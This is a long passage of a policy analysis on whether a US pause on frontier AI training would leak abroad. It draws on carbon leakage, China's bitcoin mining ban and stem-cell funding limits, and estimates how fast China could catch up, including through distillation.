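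Supporters can make the opposite mistake if they show that few companies would relocate and conclude that the lead is safe. Climate policy has had similar confusions. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* warns that policies that don't distinguish between types of leakage can have high opportunity costs.

### Carbon prices in Europe

Before governments had much experience with limits on carbon, economists estimated leakage with models of the world economy. The IPCC report describes one by the economist Paltsev that simulated the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. Paltsev estimated leakage at 10.5%, with a range of 5–15% depending on assumptions such as how easily capital moves between countries. Chemicals contributed 20% of the leakage, and iron and steel 16%. The report adds that other models gave widely varying results.

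The European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, has since provided a real test. Under it, power stations and many factories need a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019) studied companies that already operated in several regions, where leakage should be easiest to find because these companies could shift production between regions. Their data covered the emissions of 1,122 companies by region from 2007 to 2014, and the system applied to 261 of them. The researchers found no evidence that it had moved emissions out of Europe, even within energy-intensive companies or towards countries with lax climate policies.

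Studies using other data agree. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) examined trade flows and the carbon emitted in making the traded goods, and found no sign that the system had caused leakage. German researchers used confidential central bank records of foreign investment and found that the system had not caused the vast majority of internationally active German companies to invest more abroad, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade*.

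The models may still be right. Studies of companies and trade can detect production that moves abroad, but they would largely miss the extra fuel that foreigners burn when European restraint makes it cheaper. The policy they examined was also mild. Permits cost less than €10 a tonne in the last years of the multinational study, and the EU gave many exposed factories free permits. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues limit their conclusion to "modest differences in carbon prices". World Commerce Review's *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border* argues that findings of little leakage assume market conditions that tighter EU climate targets could quickly change.

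A steelmaker can pay a small charge and stay where it is, but an AI company can't pay to escape a ban on frontier training, so it would have a much stronger reason to consider training abroad. The European results are therefore better evidence about a mild slowdown, such as one caused by fees or testing requirements, than about a full pause.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

In May and June 2021 the Chinese authorities ordered bitcoin miners to stop. Miners use specialised machines to compete at solving computing puzzles, and winners receive new coins. The ban resembles a pause on AI training in one important respect, because it targeted an activity that consists of running a great many chips.

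The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where Bitcoin mining takes place using the locations of miners' internet connections, supplied by mining pools (groups of miners who share their winnings). *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the world's mining power fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share before the crackdown. Some of it returned in July and August as miners set up their machines in other countries. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) reports that the total had almost fully recovered by 21 December and reached a new record in February 2022. The shares of the main countries changed as follows.

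| Share of world mining power | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% reported | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

China's main rival gained the most. The world total had almost returned to its old level, so growth abroad must have replaced nearly everything China had lost. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore puts leakage at almost 100% within about six months.

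That figure is probably too high, because mining was already leaving China. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* shows that China's share of mining fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the ban, while the American share quadrupled. Some of the later American growth would have happened anyway and should not count as leakage.

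There is a theoretical reason, though, to expect leakage from a bitcoin mining ban to be close to 100%. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) explains that the number of new coins doesn't depend on how many people are mining. If a ban removes 40% of the world's mining power, the remaining 60% shares the same reward, so each machine outside the country earns about two-thirds more. This attracts new mining until profits return to normal, which should happen at about the old world total if the price of bitcoin doesn't change. The displaced machines were also easy to move, so the recovery didn't have to wait for factories to make new ones.

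The countries that received the machines had little time to prepare. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of processors crossing the border from China, and local mining companies overwhelmed with calls from owners who wanted space. By winter, Kazakhstan was facing repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown. Its government raised taxes on mining and acted against unregistered miners, and the country's share of world mining fell.

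Some of the mining that seemed to leave China never did. Reported Chinese activity was zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22% of the world total in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. It thinks many had kept working all along, using foreign internet connections to hide their location until they felt confident enough to use Chinese ones. Germany and Ireland had suspiciously high shares in the same data, though the centre knew of no significant mining in either. Nearly five years after the ban, China still had 12% of the world's mining power, according to industry data in Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026). So the ban caused both leakage and evasion, and for several months even specialists could not tell them apart. Miners could split their work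 among small sites with their own electricity, which would be much harder with a frontier training run.

The bitcoin case also shows how leakage can exceed 100%. Ibañez and colleagues estimate that a mining ban in a country with clean electricity would raise the world's carbon emissions, because the same amount of mining would move to places with dirtier power. Their estimate calls for some caution, because their model assumes that all the mining moves, in proportion to where miners already are, and because they work for organisations that study and promote digital currencies. An older forecast that they cite, by Sang and colleagues, suggests that the effect depends on where the miners go. It predicted that a Chinese ban would cut emissions by 0.2% if miners spread out in proportion to existing shares, but raise them by 4.4% if they moved to the most profitable places. By the same logic,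 a pause could increase the danger from AI even if only some of the training moved abroad, provided the new hosts were much less careful.

### American limits on stem-cell research

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal grants only for cell lines that already existed. The restriction was much weaker than a ban, because private and state funders could still pay for work on new lines. The restriction lasted until March 2009. Many people expected American science to fall behind, and two careful studies have tested whether it did.

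*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted how often later papers by American and foreign scientists cited 16 important stem-cell papers from before the policy. It compared these counts with citations to 51 papers on RNA interference, another American breakthrough of 1998 that the policy didn't affect. If the American share of follow-on work fell in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause. The paper found that American output was 35–40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators led the recovery.

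In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted all the papers on these cells that they could find up to 2010, a total of 1,847. The American share was 34%, the same as in RNA interference and higher than the 29% in other stem-cell research. They concluded that the policy had no significant overall effect after an early lag. The two studies are compatible, since both found an early dip and a later recovery.

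Much of the replacement money came from inside the United States. States provided $250 million for this research in 2007. Publications grew quickly in states that had started funding early, such as California, and declined in states that provided nothing. American scientists also worked more with colleagues in countries with permissive rules. A national ban on frontier training would leave no domestic alternative, because no state could exempt its companies from a federal law.

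Countries where law or strong cultural norms restricted the research are therefore a closer parallel. Vakili and colleagues found that this group, which included Germany, Japan, France and Italy, had only 11% of the world's papers on embryonic stem cells, compared with 25% of those on RNA interference. Permissive countries had 54% of the stem-cell papers and 37% of those on RNA interference. Among these, Israel and Singapore each had 4% of the stem-cell papers but only 1% in RNA interference. China was also permissive but had just 6% of the stem-cell papers, compared with 13% in RNA interference, so a rival that allows what others forbid doesn't automatically benefit the most.

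These figures measure relative loss better than leakage. If German scientists write fewer papers, Germany's share falls and other countries' shares rise, even if scientists elsewhere write no more than before. Better evidence of leakage comes from interviews by Dominique McMahon, which Vakili and colleagues quote. People working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil told her that the reluctance of the United States and some other countries had made it a strategic field to enter. Opponents of an AI pause fear that rivals would react the same way.

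The evidence on emigration is weaker. Aaron Levine of Princeton surveyed American scientists for *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). He wrote, as quoted in California Stem Cell Report (2006), that stem-cell scientists were significantly more likely than colleagues in less controversial fields to have had a job offer in the past year, especially from abroad. But Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* reports that a disproportionate number of the offers came from California, and that these helped keep researchers in the country. A job offer also doesn't show that a scientist moved. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive rules helped predict which countries scientists preferred, but that China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora.

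### What makes an activity leak

Leakage from the bitcoin ban was much larger than anything researchers have found in European manufacturing, partly because the ban was so severe and partly because mining machines are much easier to move than steelworks. Operations that don't depend on moving equipment recover even faster, according to *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which measured how evenly control of a digital currency was spread among the people who run its network. By that measure, Bitcoin took more than six months to recover from China's ban. Solana, whose operators need digital tokens instead of specialised machines, took about 49 days to recover after a hosting company shut many of them out.

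In frontier AI, researchers, money and copies of trained models can cross borders quickly, but data centres can't. Data centre owners would also have less reason to ship their chips abroad than Chinese cryptocurrency miners had, because the chips could still run existing models during a pause, whereas mining machines had no other legal use in China.

Leakage happens faster when other countries are ready to host the activity. Miners needed little more than cheap electricity, which many countries could offer, and Kazakhstan already had a mining industry. In stem cell research, only a handful of laboratories worldwide had the necessary skills in 2001, so American scientists had few potential partners abroad. Few countries could quickly accommodate a frontier training run, so relocation would probably cause little leakage. But leakage could also happen without any American company moving, because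 China already has AI companies that could take on extra customers, staff and investment.

Leakage also depends on whether buyers can tell the foreign product from the domestic one. A bitcoin is the same wherever it is mined, and because the reward was fixed, miners elsewhere gained what Chinese miners lost. AI models differ in quality, and some customers won't trust a foreign one with their data. American models would still be the best available when a pause began, so customers would have little reason to switch. They would have more reason once foreign models overtook the American ones, which suggests that leakage through this channel would be low in a short pause and higher in a long one.

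The clearest difference between frontier AI and bitcoin mining is that frontier AI has supply chokepoints. Once miners had their machines, no government outside China could cut them off from anything they needed, because they could find it elsewhere. Frontier training depends on advanced chips, whose production relies on a few companies in the United States and allied countries. This suggests leakage would be lower for AI, as long as those governments keep their export controls in force during the pause and stop American companies from training in data centres abroad.

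## Could American AI companies, chips and researchers move abroad

Moving abroad would be harder for an American AI company than it was for Chinese bitcoin miners, who could load their machines onto trucks and start work in Kazakhstan soon afterwards. To keep training during a pause, the company would need a huge number of chips, a data centre to run them, specialised staff and billions of dollars. The US government has some legal power over each of these.

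### Companies

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop a frontier developer from emigrating and probably would. According to the post, a company that wanted to escape American authority altogether would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it, because it would still be subject to American law if it kept renting American data centres.

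According to Redwood Research, the president could block most of a move abroad without asking Congress. The Export Administration Regulations cover AI chips, and shipping a chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner stays the same. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) could be used for money and intellectual property. It allows the president to freeze assets and block transactions involving a foreign interest if he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Violating either can lead to prison. A secret move would be close to impossible, since smugglers often handle a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier company would have to move millions.

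A company could instead abandon its American assets and start again elsewhere, but Redwood Research thinks it would then fall behind its competitors. It would lose American investors, and any bank that wanted to do business in the United States would have to refuse it as a customer. Washington could also threaten to cut chipmakers off from American equipment and software if they supplied the company. It would have few other suppliers to turn to, because one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

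The argument is strongest for chips, because they are physical objects that customs officers can stop and because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review in 2018.

IEEPA is easier to challenge in court. It requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and a company leaving to avoid an American pause is a domestic problem, at least until it has moved. Redwood Research expects courts to read that condition broadly. It also doesn't consider the court ruling against President Trump's tariffs an obstacle, because tariffs are taxes and a ban on transactions is not. But IEEPA doesn't let the president restrict most exports of information, and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exception to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. A company could argue that the exception covers its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No court is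 publicly known to have settled the question.

Export controls on model weights are also weak. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* says that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal, but a commenter on the LessWrong version doubted that export rules currently cover weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework. A new rule could restore the control, but enforcing it would depend on deterrence because a copy of the weights fits on a few storage drives.

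The government must also be willing to use these powers. Redwood Research expects overwhelming support for blocking a departure, because both parties treat the American lead in AI as a matter of national security. Another commenter replied that the same government was allowing chip sales to China. In January 2026 it began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 chips case by case, which could allow exports of up to a million chips, according to the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The post's author conceded that this was weak evidence of a more permissive attitude, but pointed out that chip sales keep profits, jobs and tax revenue in the United States, whereas a company that emigrates takes them away.

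That is a fair reply about emigration, but a company could evade a pause without emigrating. If the law applied only to training on American soil, a company could keep its headquarters in San Francisco and train its models in Abu Dhabi. Its profits and most of its staff would stay at home, so the government would have much less reason to object. A president who had signed the pause reluctantly might even prefer this. Offshore training by American companies is therefore a more realistic danger than the emigration Redwood Research rules out, and it depends on how many chips the companies can use abroad.

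### Chips and data centres

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up there. About 10% went to China, including Chinese-made chips, and roughly 18% went to all other countries. The American share has been growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures, puts it at 60–63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

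American companies also own data centres abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including compute outside the United States, according to Epoch AI. Oracle and others have been expanding quickly in Malaysia, Taipei Times (2025) reported.

The most ambitious foreign site is a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The American and Emirati presidents attended its unveiling in May 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project, and its partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center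 plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished by October 2026.

NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* describes a frontier cluster of about 200,000 chips that needs about 300 megawatts. At that ratio, the site's first phase, at 200 megawatts, could power roughly 130,000 chips, and the completed cluster, at a gigawatt, roughly 670,000, though newer chips draw more power and do more work. According to the Mint article, a run well beyond the frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips. The completed cluster might have that many, but the first phase probably won't.

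The UAE also needs American permission for the chips. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Washington can refuse to license more, but would struggle to recover chips that have already arrived. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes the sales as part of a deliberate "Compute Diplomacy", so Washington is currently widening a route it would have to close during a pause.

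War has made the Gulf a less attractive refuge. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials now expect to spread the project's later phases over several sites, and are considering air defences and underground buildings. But construction continues, and Humain still plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity in Saudi Arabia, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

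Training that moved to Abu Dhabi wouldn't directly help China. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for American chips. But a pause that only moved training there would make the world no safer from loss of control.

### Chips that China can rent

China can gain compute without importing chips, because a company can use chips in another country by logging in remotely, as the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has legally used 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by NDTV. Nobody outside the industry knows how common this is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip) and lists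 remote access as one of the two largest sources of uncertainty.

An American pause could make chips easier to rent. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, so if they stopped training, the owners would look for other customers. Some chips would be used to run existing models instead. Others might become cheaper to rent, including those in Malaysia or the Gulf, where an American ban on training might not apply. This could happen within months, because nobody would have to build or ship anything.

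Smuggling is the other large uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's compute. Most of this smuggling was unrelated to a pause, so it isn't leakage, but the existing networks could carry more chips if American demand fell and chips became easier to buy.

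### The slow drift of new data centres

Existing chips quickly become a small share of the world's AI compute. Total compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If that continued, the chips in use today would make up only 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. A government that paused training could keep every existing chip in the country and still see most of the world's compute end up elsewhere.

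Suppose the United States starts with 72% of the world's compute and a pause cuts its share of new chips from 78% to 50%, an invented figure. After a year it would have 57% of the total, compared with 76% without the pause. After two years it would have 52%. A six-month pause would reduce the US share much less than this arithmetic suggests, because companies have already signed contracts and started construction for the chips arriving in the next few months. Even with both governments behind it, Stargate UAE took about a year and a half to go from its unveiling to an almost finished first phase.

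Redwood Research thinks a gradual move would also provoke the government, and the Biden administration briefly adopted a rule requiring companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States. But each new foreign data centre looks like an ordinary investment. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace already calls the American lead in data centre construction fragile, because of local opposition, permitting rules and limited electricity supply. If companies built more abroad during a pause, officials would struggle to tell how much of the increase was due to the pause.

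Stopping AI chips from moving abroad could help China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that limits on chip exports to countries such as Malaysia, India and Saudi Arabia might encourage an alternative set of AI technologies with China as its leading contributor. Those countries' plans depend on getting more compute, and if the United States will neither train new models nor sell them chips, China becomes a more attractive partner.

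### Allied countries as hosts

If the United States paused, a group of rich democracies could also try to continue frontier development. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries outside the United States and China pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models together. It cites plans for five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027.

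The paper is advocacy, and its own figures show how far behind these countries are in computing power. In its count of large computing clusters in October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The count covers only part of the world's compute, so the ratios matter more than the totals. The paper projects that the cost of a leading cluster will rise from $5.7 billion in 2026 to $20.6 billion in 2028.

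These plans assume that the United States keeps advancing the frontier, and Abecassis and colleagues say that keeping up with it would probably take significantly more investment. If American training stopped, allied countries would have a fixed target, and a project that now looks hopeless might become worth funding. The project would take years, and a six-month pause would end before the partners had agreed on a site. It would also depend on Washington letting its allies buy the chips.

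### Researchers

Researchers are harder to keep in the country than chips. According to the Redwood Research post, American staff can probably leave and join foreign companies, but they can't take enough money, chips or intellectual property with them to matter. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral, a French AI company, and the American government didn't object. Mistral has built respectable models without reaching the frontier, which supports the argument so far. A pause would test it more severely, because the frontier would stop advancing and many more researchers might be looking for work.

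Many researchers in American laboratories come from other countries. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, in 2022. Of those it placed in the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degrees in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. China's share has probably grown since then. A more recent ranking by The Economist, reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), also puts the two countries well ahead of the rest.

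Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They conclude that those countries could bring many of them home. The number is so high partly because it includes researchers who were born in, say, Canada or India but have spent their whole careers in California, and who may not want to return.

Some prominent researchers have recently moved from American to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in 2025, and Yao Shunyu later left OpenAI for Tencent. Both left while American companies were training without a pause, but these cases don't show how many researchers leave each year or how a pause would change that number.

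Immigration rules could make the loss worse. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled employees, usually has 60 days to find another employer after losing a job. Chinese and Indian citizens often wait many years for permanent residence, because no country's citizens can normally receive more than 7% of the employment-based places. If a pause led to layoffs, some researchers would have to leave the country. Companies could avoid most layoffs in a short pause by moving people to safety research and services based on existing models. The Sanders–Casar bill would make this harder, because its ban also covers fine-tuning.

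Export law gives the government a partial way to respond. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export", unless the person is a permanent resident or has similar protection. If the government put frontier training methods on the control list, a company would need a licence before a Chinese employee on a temporary visa could work with them. The rules don't cover published research, and officials can hardly monitor what a former employee remembers. The rules could also backfire by giving researchers who lose access to interesting work another reason to take jobs in China.

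The United States set a stricter precedent in the chip industry in October 2022, when it required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping Chinese companies make advanced chips. A similar rule for frontier training could keep Americans out of Chinese AI laboratories, but it would not apply to Chinese citizens who had gone home and given up American residence.

### Money

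If 5% of American private AI investment moved to China, private AI investment there would more than double. In 2025, this investment came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), although Chinese state funds make the comparison less exact.

Most of that money couldn't legally move to China. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the Sanders–Casar bill. China also limits foreign ownership of many internet businesses. The American rules generally exempt publicly traded shares, so investors could still buy into listed Chinese companies. That raises the share price, but gives a company new money only if it issues more shares.

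Money is also of limited use to a Chinese laboratory that can't get chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Extra investment would therefore help Chinese companies mainly by letting them rent chips abroad, so a rule against renting would also reduce the damage from any money that got through.

American investors would have easier options at home, such as paying for data centres that run existing models, backing companies that build products on those models, or leaving AI altogether. Some would turn to laboratories in allied countries. One commenter on the Redwood Research post thought capital was the main obstacle to leaving, since American venture investment of all kinds reached $340 billion in 2025, compared with $58 billion in Europe. This makes Europe a poor destination for a company cut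 off from American investors, but a laboratory such as Mistral could still raise money from American funds if they could legally invest there.

Gulf governments are freer to move their money, because it isn't American. In November 2026, funds in the region were reportedly in talks to join a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If OpenAI could no longer train frontier models, those funds might instead spend more on their own data centres and try to hire people to use them.

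### How soon each channel could leak

The table gives rough judgements for a pause that covers training in the United States and leaves other American laws as they are.

| What moves | How soon it could matter | Where it would probably go | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole American company | Unlikely even over several years | The Gulf or an allied country | Chip controls, asset freezes, lack of capital |
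| An American company's training runs | Months for smaller runs, a year or more for the largest | The UAE first | Few large clusters abroad |
| Chips rented to Chinese companies | Months | China | Few legal barriers at present |
| New data centres | One to three years | The Gulf, South-East Asia, Europe | Construction time, American chip licences |
| Researchers | Months for individuals, longer for whole teams | Allied countries, and China for some Chinese citizens | Shortage of chips and money abroad |
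| American capital | Months | Existing models, allied laboratories, other industries | Investment rules, where China is concerned |
| Gulf capital | Months to commit, years to build | The Gulf | American chip licences |

Rented chips and returning researchers are the two channels that could help China during a six-month pause. They reinforce each other, since a researcher is more useful to a company that has chips. Renting is much easier to restrict than the return of researchers, because a few large American companies own most of the chips and a government can make them check who their customers are.

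## How fast a rival would catch up

How much of its lead the United States would keep after a pause depends on how large the lead is at the start and how fast Chinese companies advance in the meantime. The examples so far have mostly assumed an eight-month lead and a follower that keeps its usual pace. The real lead seems to be close to eight months. The follower's pace is much harder to predict, because Chinese companies learn a good deal from new American models, which would stop appearing during a pause.

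### The size of the lead

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April that year, scored 146.8, which puts DeepSeek at least seven and a half months behind. The error margins of the two scores overlap, though, so an average over many models is more reliable than any one comparison.

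In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 uses "backward-looking gap" to mean how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If the leader pauses, the forward-looking gap is the important one, and it can only be forecast.

Narrower measurements show shorter leads. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched frontier models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. That estimate covers only cyber tasks and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's index shows an average gap of four months since January 2026 between the best open-weight and closed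 models, but it doesn't compare countries.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, former White House AI adviser David Sacks thought the United States was six to nine months ahead, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage. One of Stanford's figures comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the answer they prefer. According to War on the Rocks, the gap between the top American and Chinese models there fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Most users may not ask questions hard enough to separate the best models, so the United States could still lead by several months on difficult work.

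Later figures look better for the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the best public American model scores 65 on another index, by the firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese one scores 47. It predicts that the American lead will grow to as much as nine months.

The true lead may be longer than any of these comparisons show, because they date models by public release. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis adds about two months for this difference, based on its author's personal estimate, which would make the lead roughly nine months. The unreleased models matter for a pause on training because American companies would still have them when the pause began.

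### What China gains from being second

According to the ChinaTalk analysis, how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI depends on drafting, which means all the ways a follower advances faster or more cheaply because a leader is ahead. The term comes from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is the best-known way for a rival to benefit from a leader's work. American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks such as maths problems and learns from what works, which uses a lot of compute. A Chinese company can skip part of that search by distilling a model that has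 already been through it. When DeepSeek trained one of its small models on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, the small model's score on a popular maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Chinese companies also distil from American models on a large scale. Toner (2026) cited to the US Senate a report by Anthropic that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation attempts. Hindustan Times says that by September Anthropic had reported more than 180 million messages to five Chinese companies over five months.

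Followers also benefit from the leader's work in ways that are harder to measure. American companies pay a premium for the newest training data and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell to others months later for far less. Chinese companies can also adopt methods that American companies have shown to work, read about promising techniques, or steal secrets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that it can be done, so they put much more effort into reproducing it.

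The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has made the most detailed estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese companies catch up. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* both use it. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, the institute estimates that distillation halves that lead to about 6.5 months, which is close to the lead that Epoch AI observes.

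A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months on this scale. Distillation is then worth two doublings, the equivalent of Chinese companies having four times as many chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, a little more than the 11 months or so on the institute's scale.

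ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States so closely. There is little evidence for this, and some of the sources that seem to agree are not independent. Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan as saying that the gap could almost double without distillation, but Khan has also written about AI policy for the Institute for Progress.

### The arithmetic of catching up

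Suppose the leader slows to a fraction k of its old pace and the follower advances at r, where 1 is the pace that both kept before. The lead then changes by (k − r) months per month:

Lead after T months = starting lead + (k − r) × T

The table starts from Epoch AI's average of seven months.

| Leader's pace (k) | Follower's pace (r) | Lead after six months | Lead is gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
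| 0 (full stop) | 1 | 1 month | 7 months |
| 0 (full stop) | 0.5 | 4 months | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 months | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.5 months | 28 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 months | Never |

Ordinary safety rules would hardly change how fast China catches up. Astral Codex Ten estimates that safety testing adds about 1% to the cost of training a model. If that added cost slowed American progress by 1% and China kept its usual pace, the American lead would shrink by about four days a year.

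In the earlier formula for relative loss, r is one plus the leakage rate. If the rival no longer had American models to learn from, r would fall below 1.

The Institute for Progress figures suggest that r would average between 0.5 and 1 during a full stop. If drafting went on helping Chinese companies as much as before, they would reach the level of the last American models in about 6.5 months. If drafting stopped helping on the first day, they would have to rely on their own research, which is about 13 months behind, so catching up should take about 13 months. The calculation assumes that Chinese research could repeat American progress unaided as fast as Americans first made it.

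The upper half of that range seems more likely while China is still behind. A ban on training would leave existing American models on sale, so Chinese companies could continue to distil them. They would also still have several months of American methods and data to absorb, some of which would get cheaper over time.

Once rivals caught up with the paused country's models, they would have nothing left to copy. Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare China to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese media paraphrase in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leader.

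Chinese companies have produced important inventions of their own, especially methods for making models more efficient, so an American pause would not necessarily stop their progress. AI Under Heaven attributes some of their reliance on distillation to a wish to move fast with few chips. Without new American models to imitate, they would have more reason to spend those chips on original research. They would probably advance more slowly after reaching the frontier than while catching up, but nobody has measured how much more slowly.

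The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that slows down before it reaches the frontier. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows there is less to learn, so diffusion fades. If u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, then at constant research speed

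Catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If half of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, u is 1 and the follower takes about 1.4 times the length of the lead to catch up. The next table applies the model to a seven-month lead.

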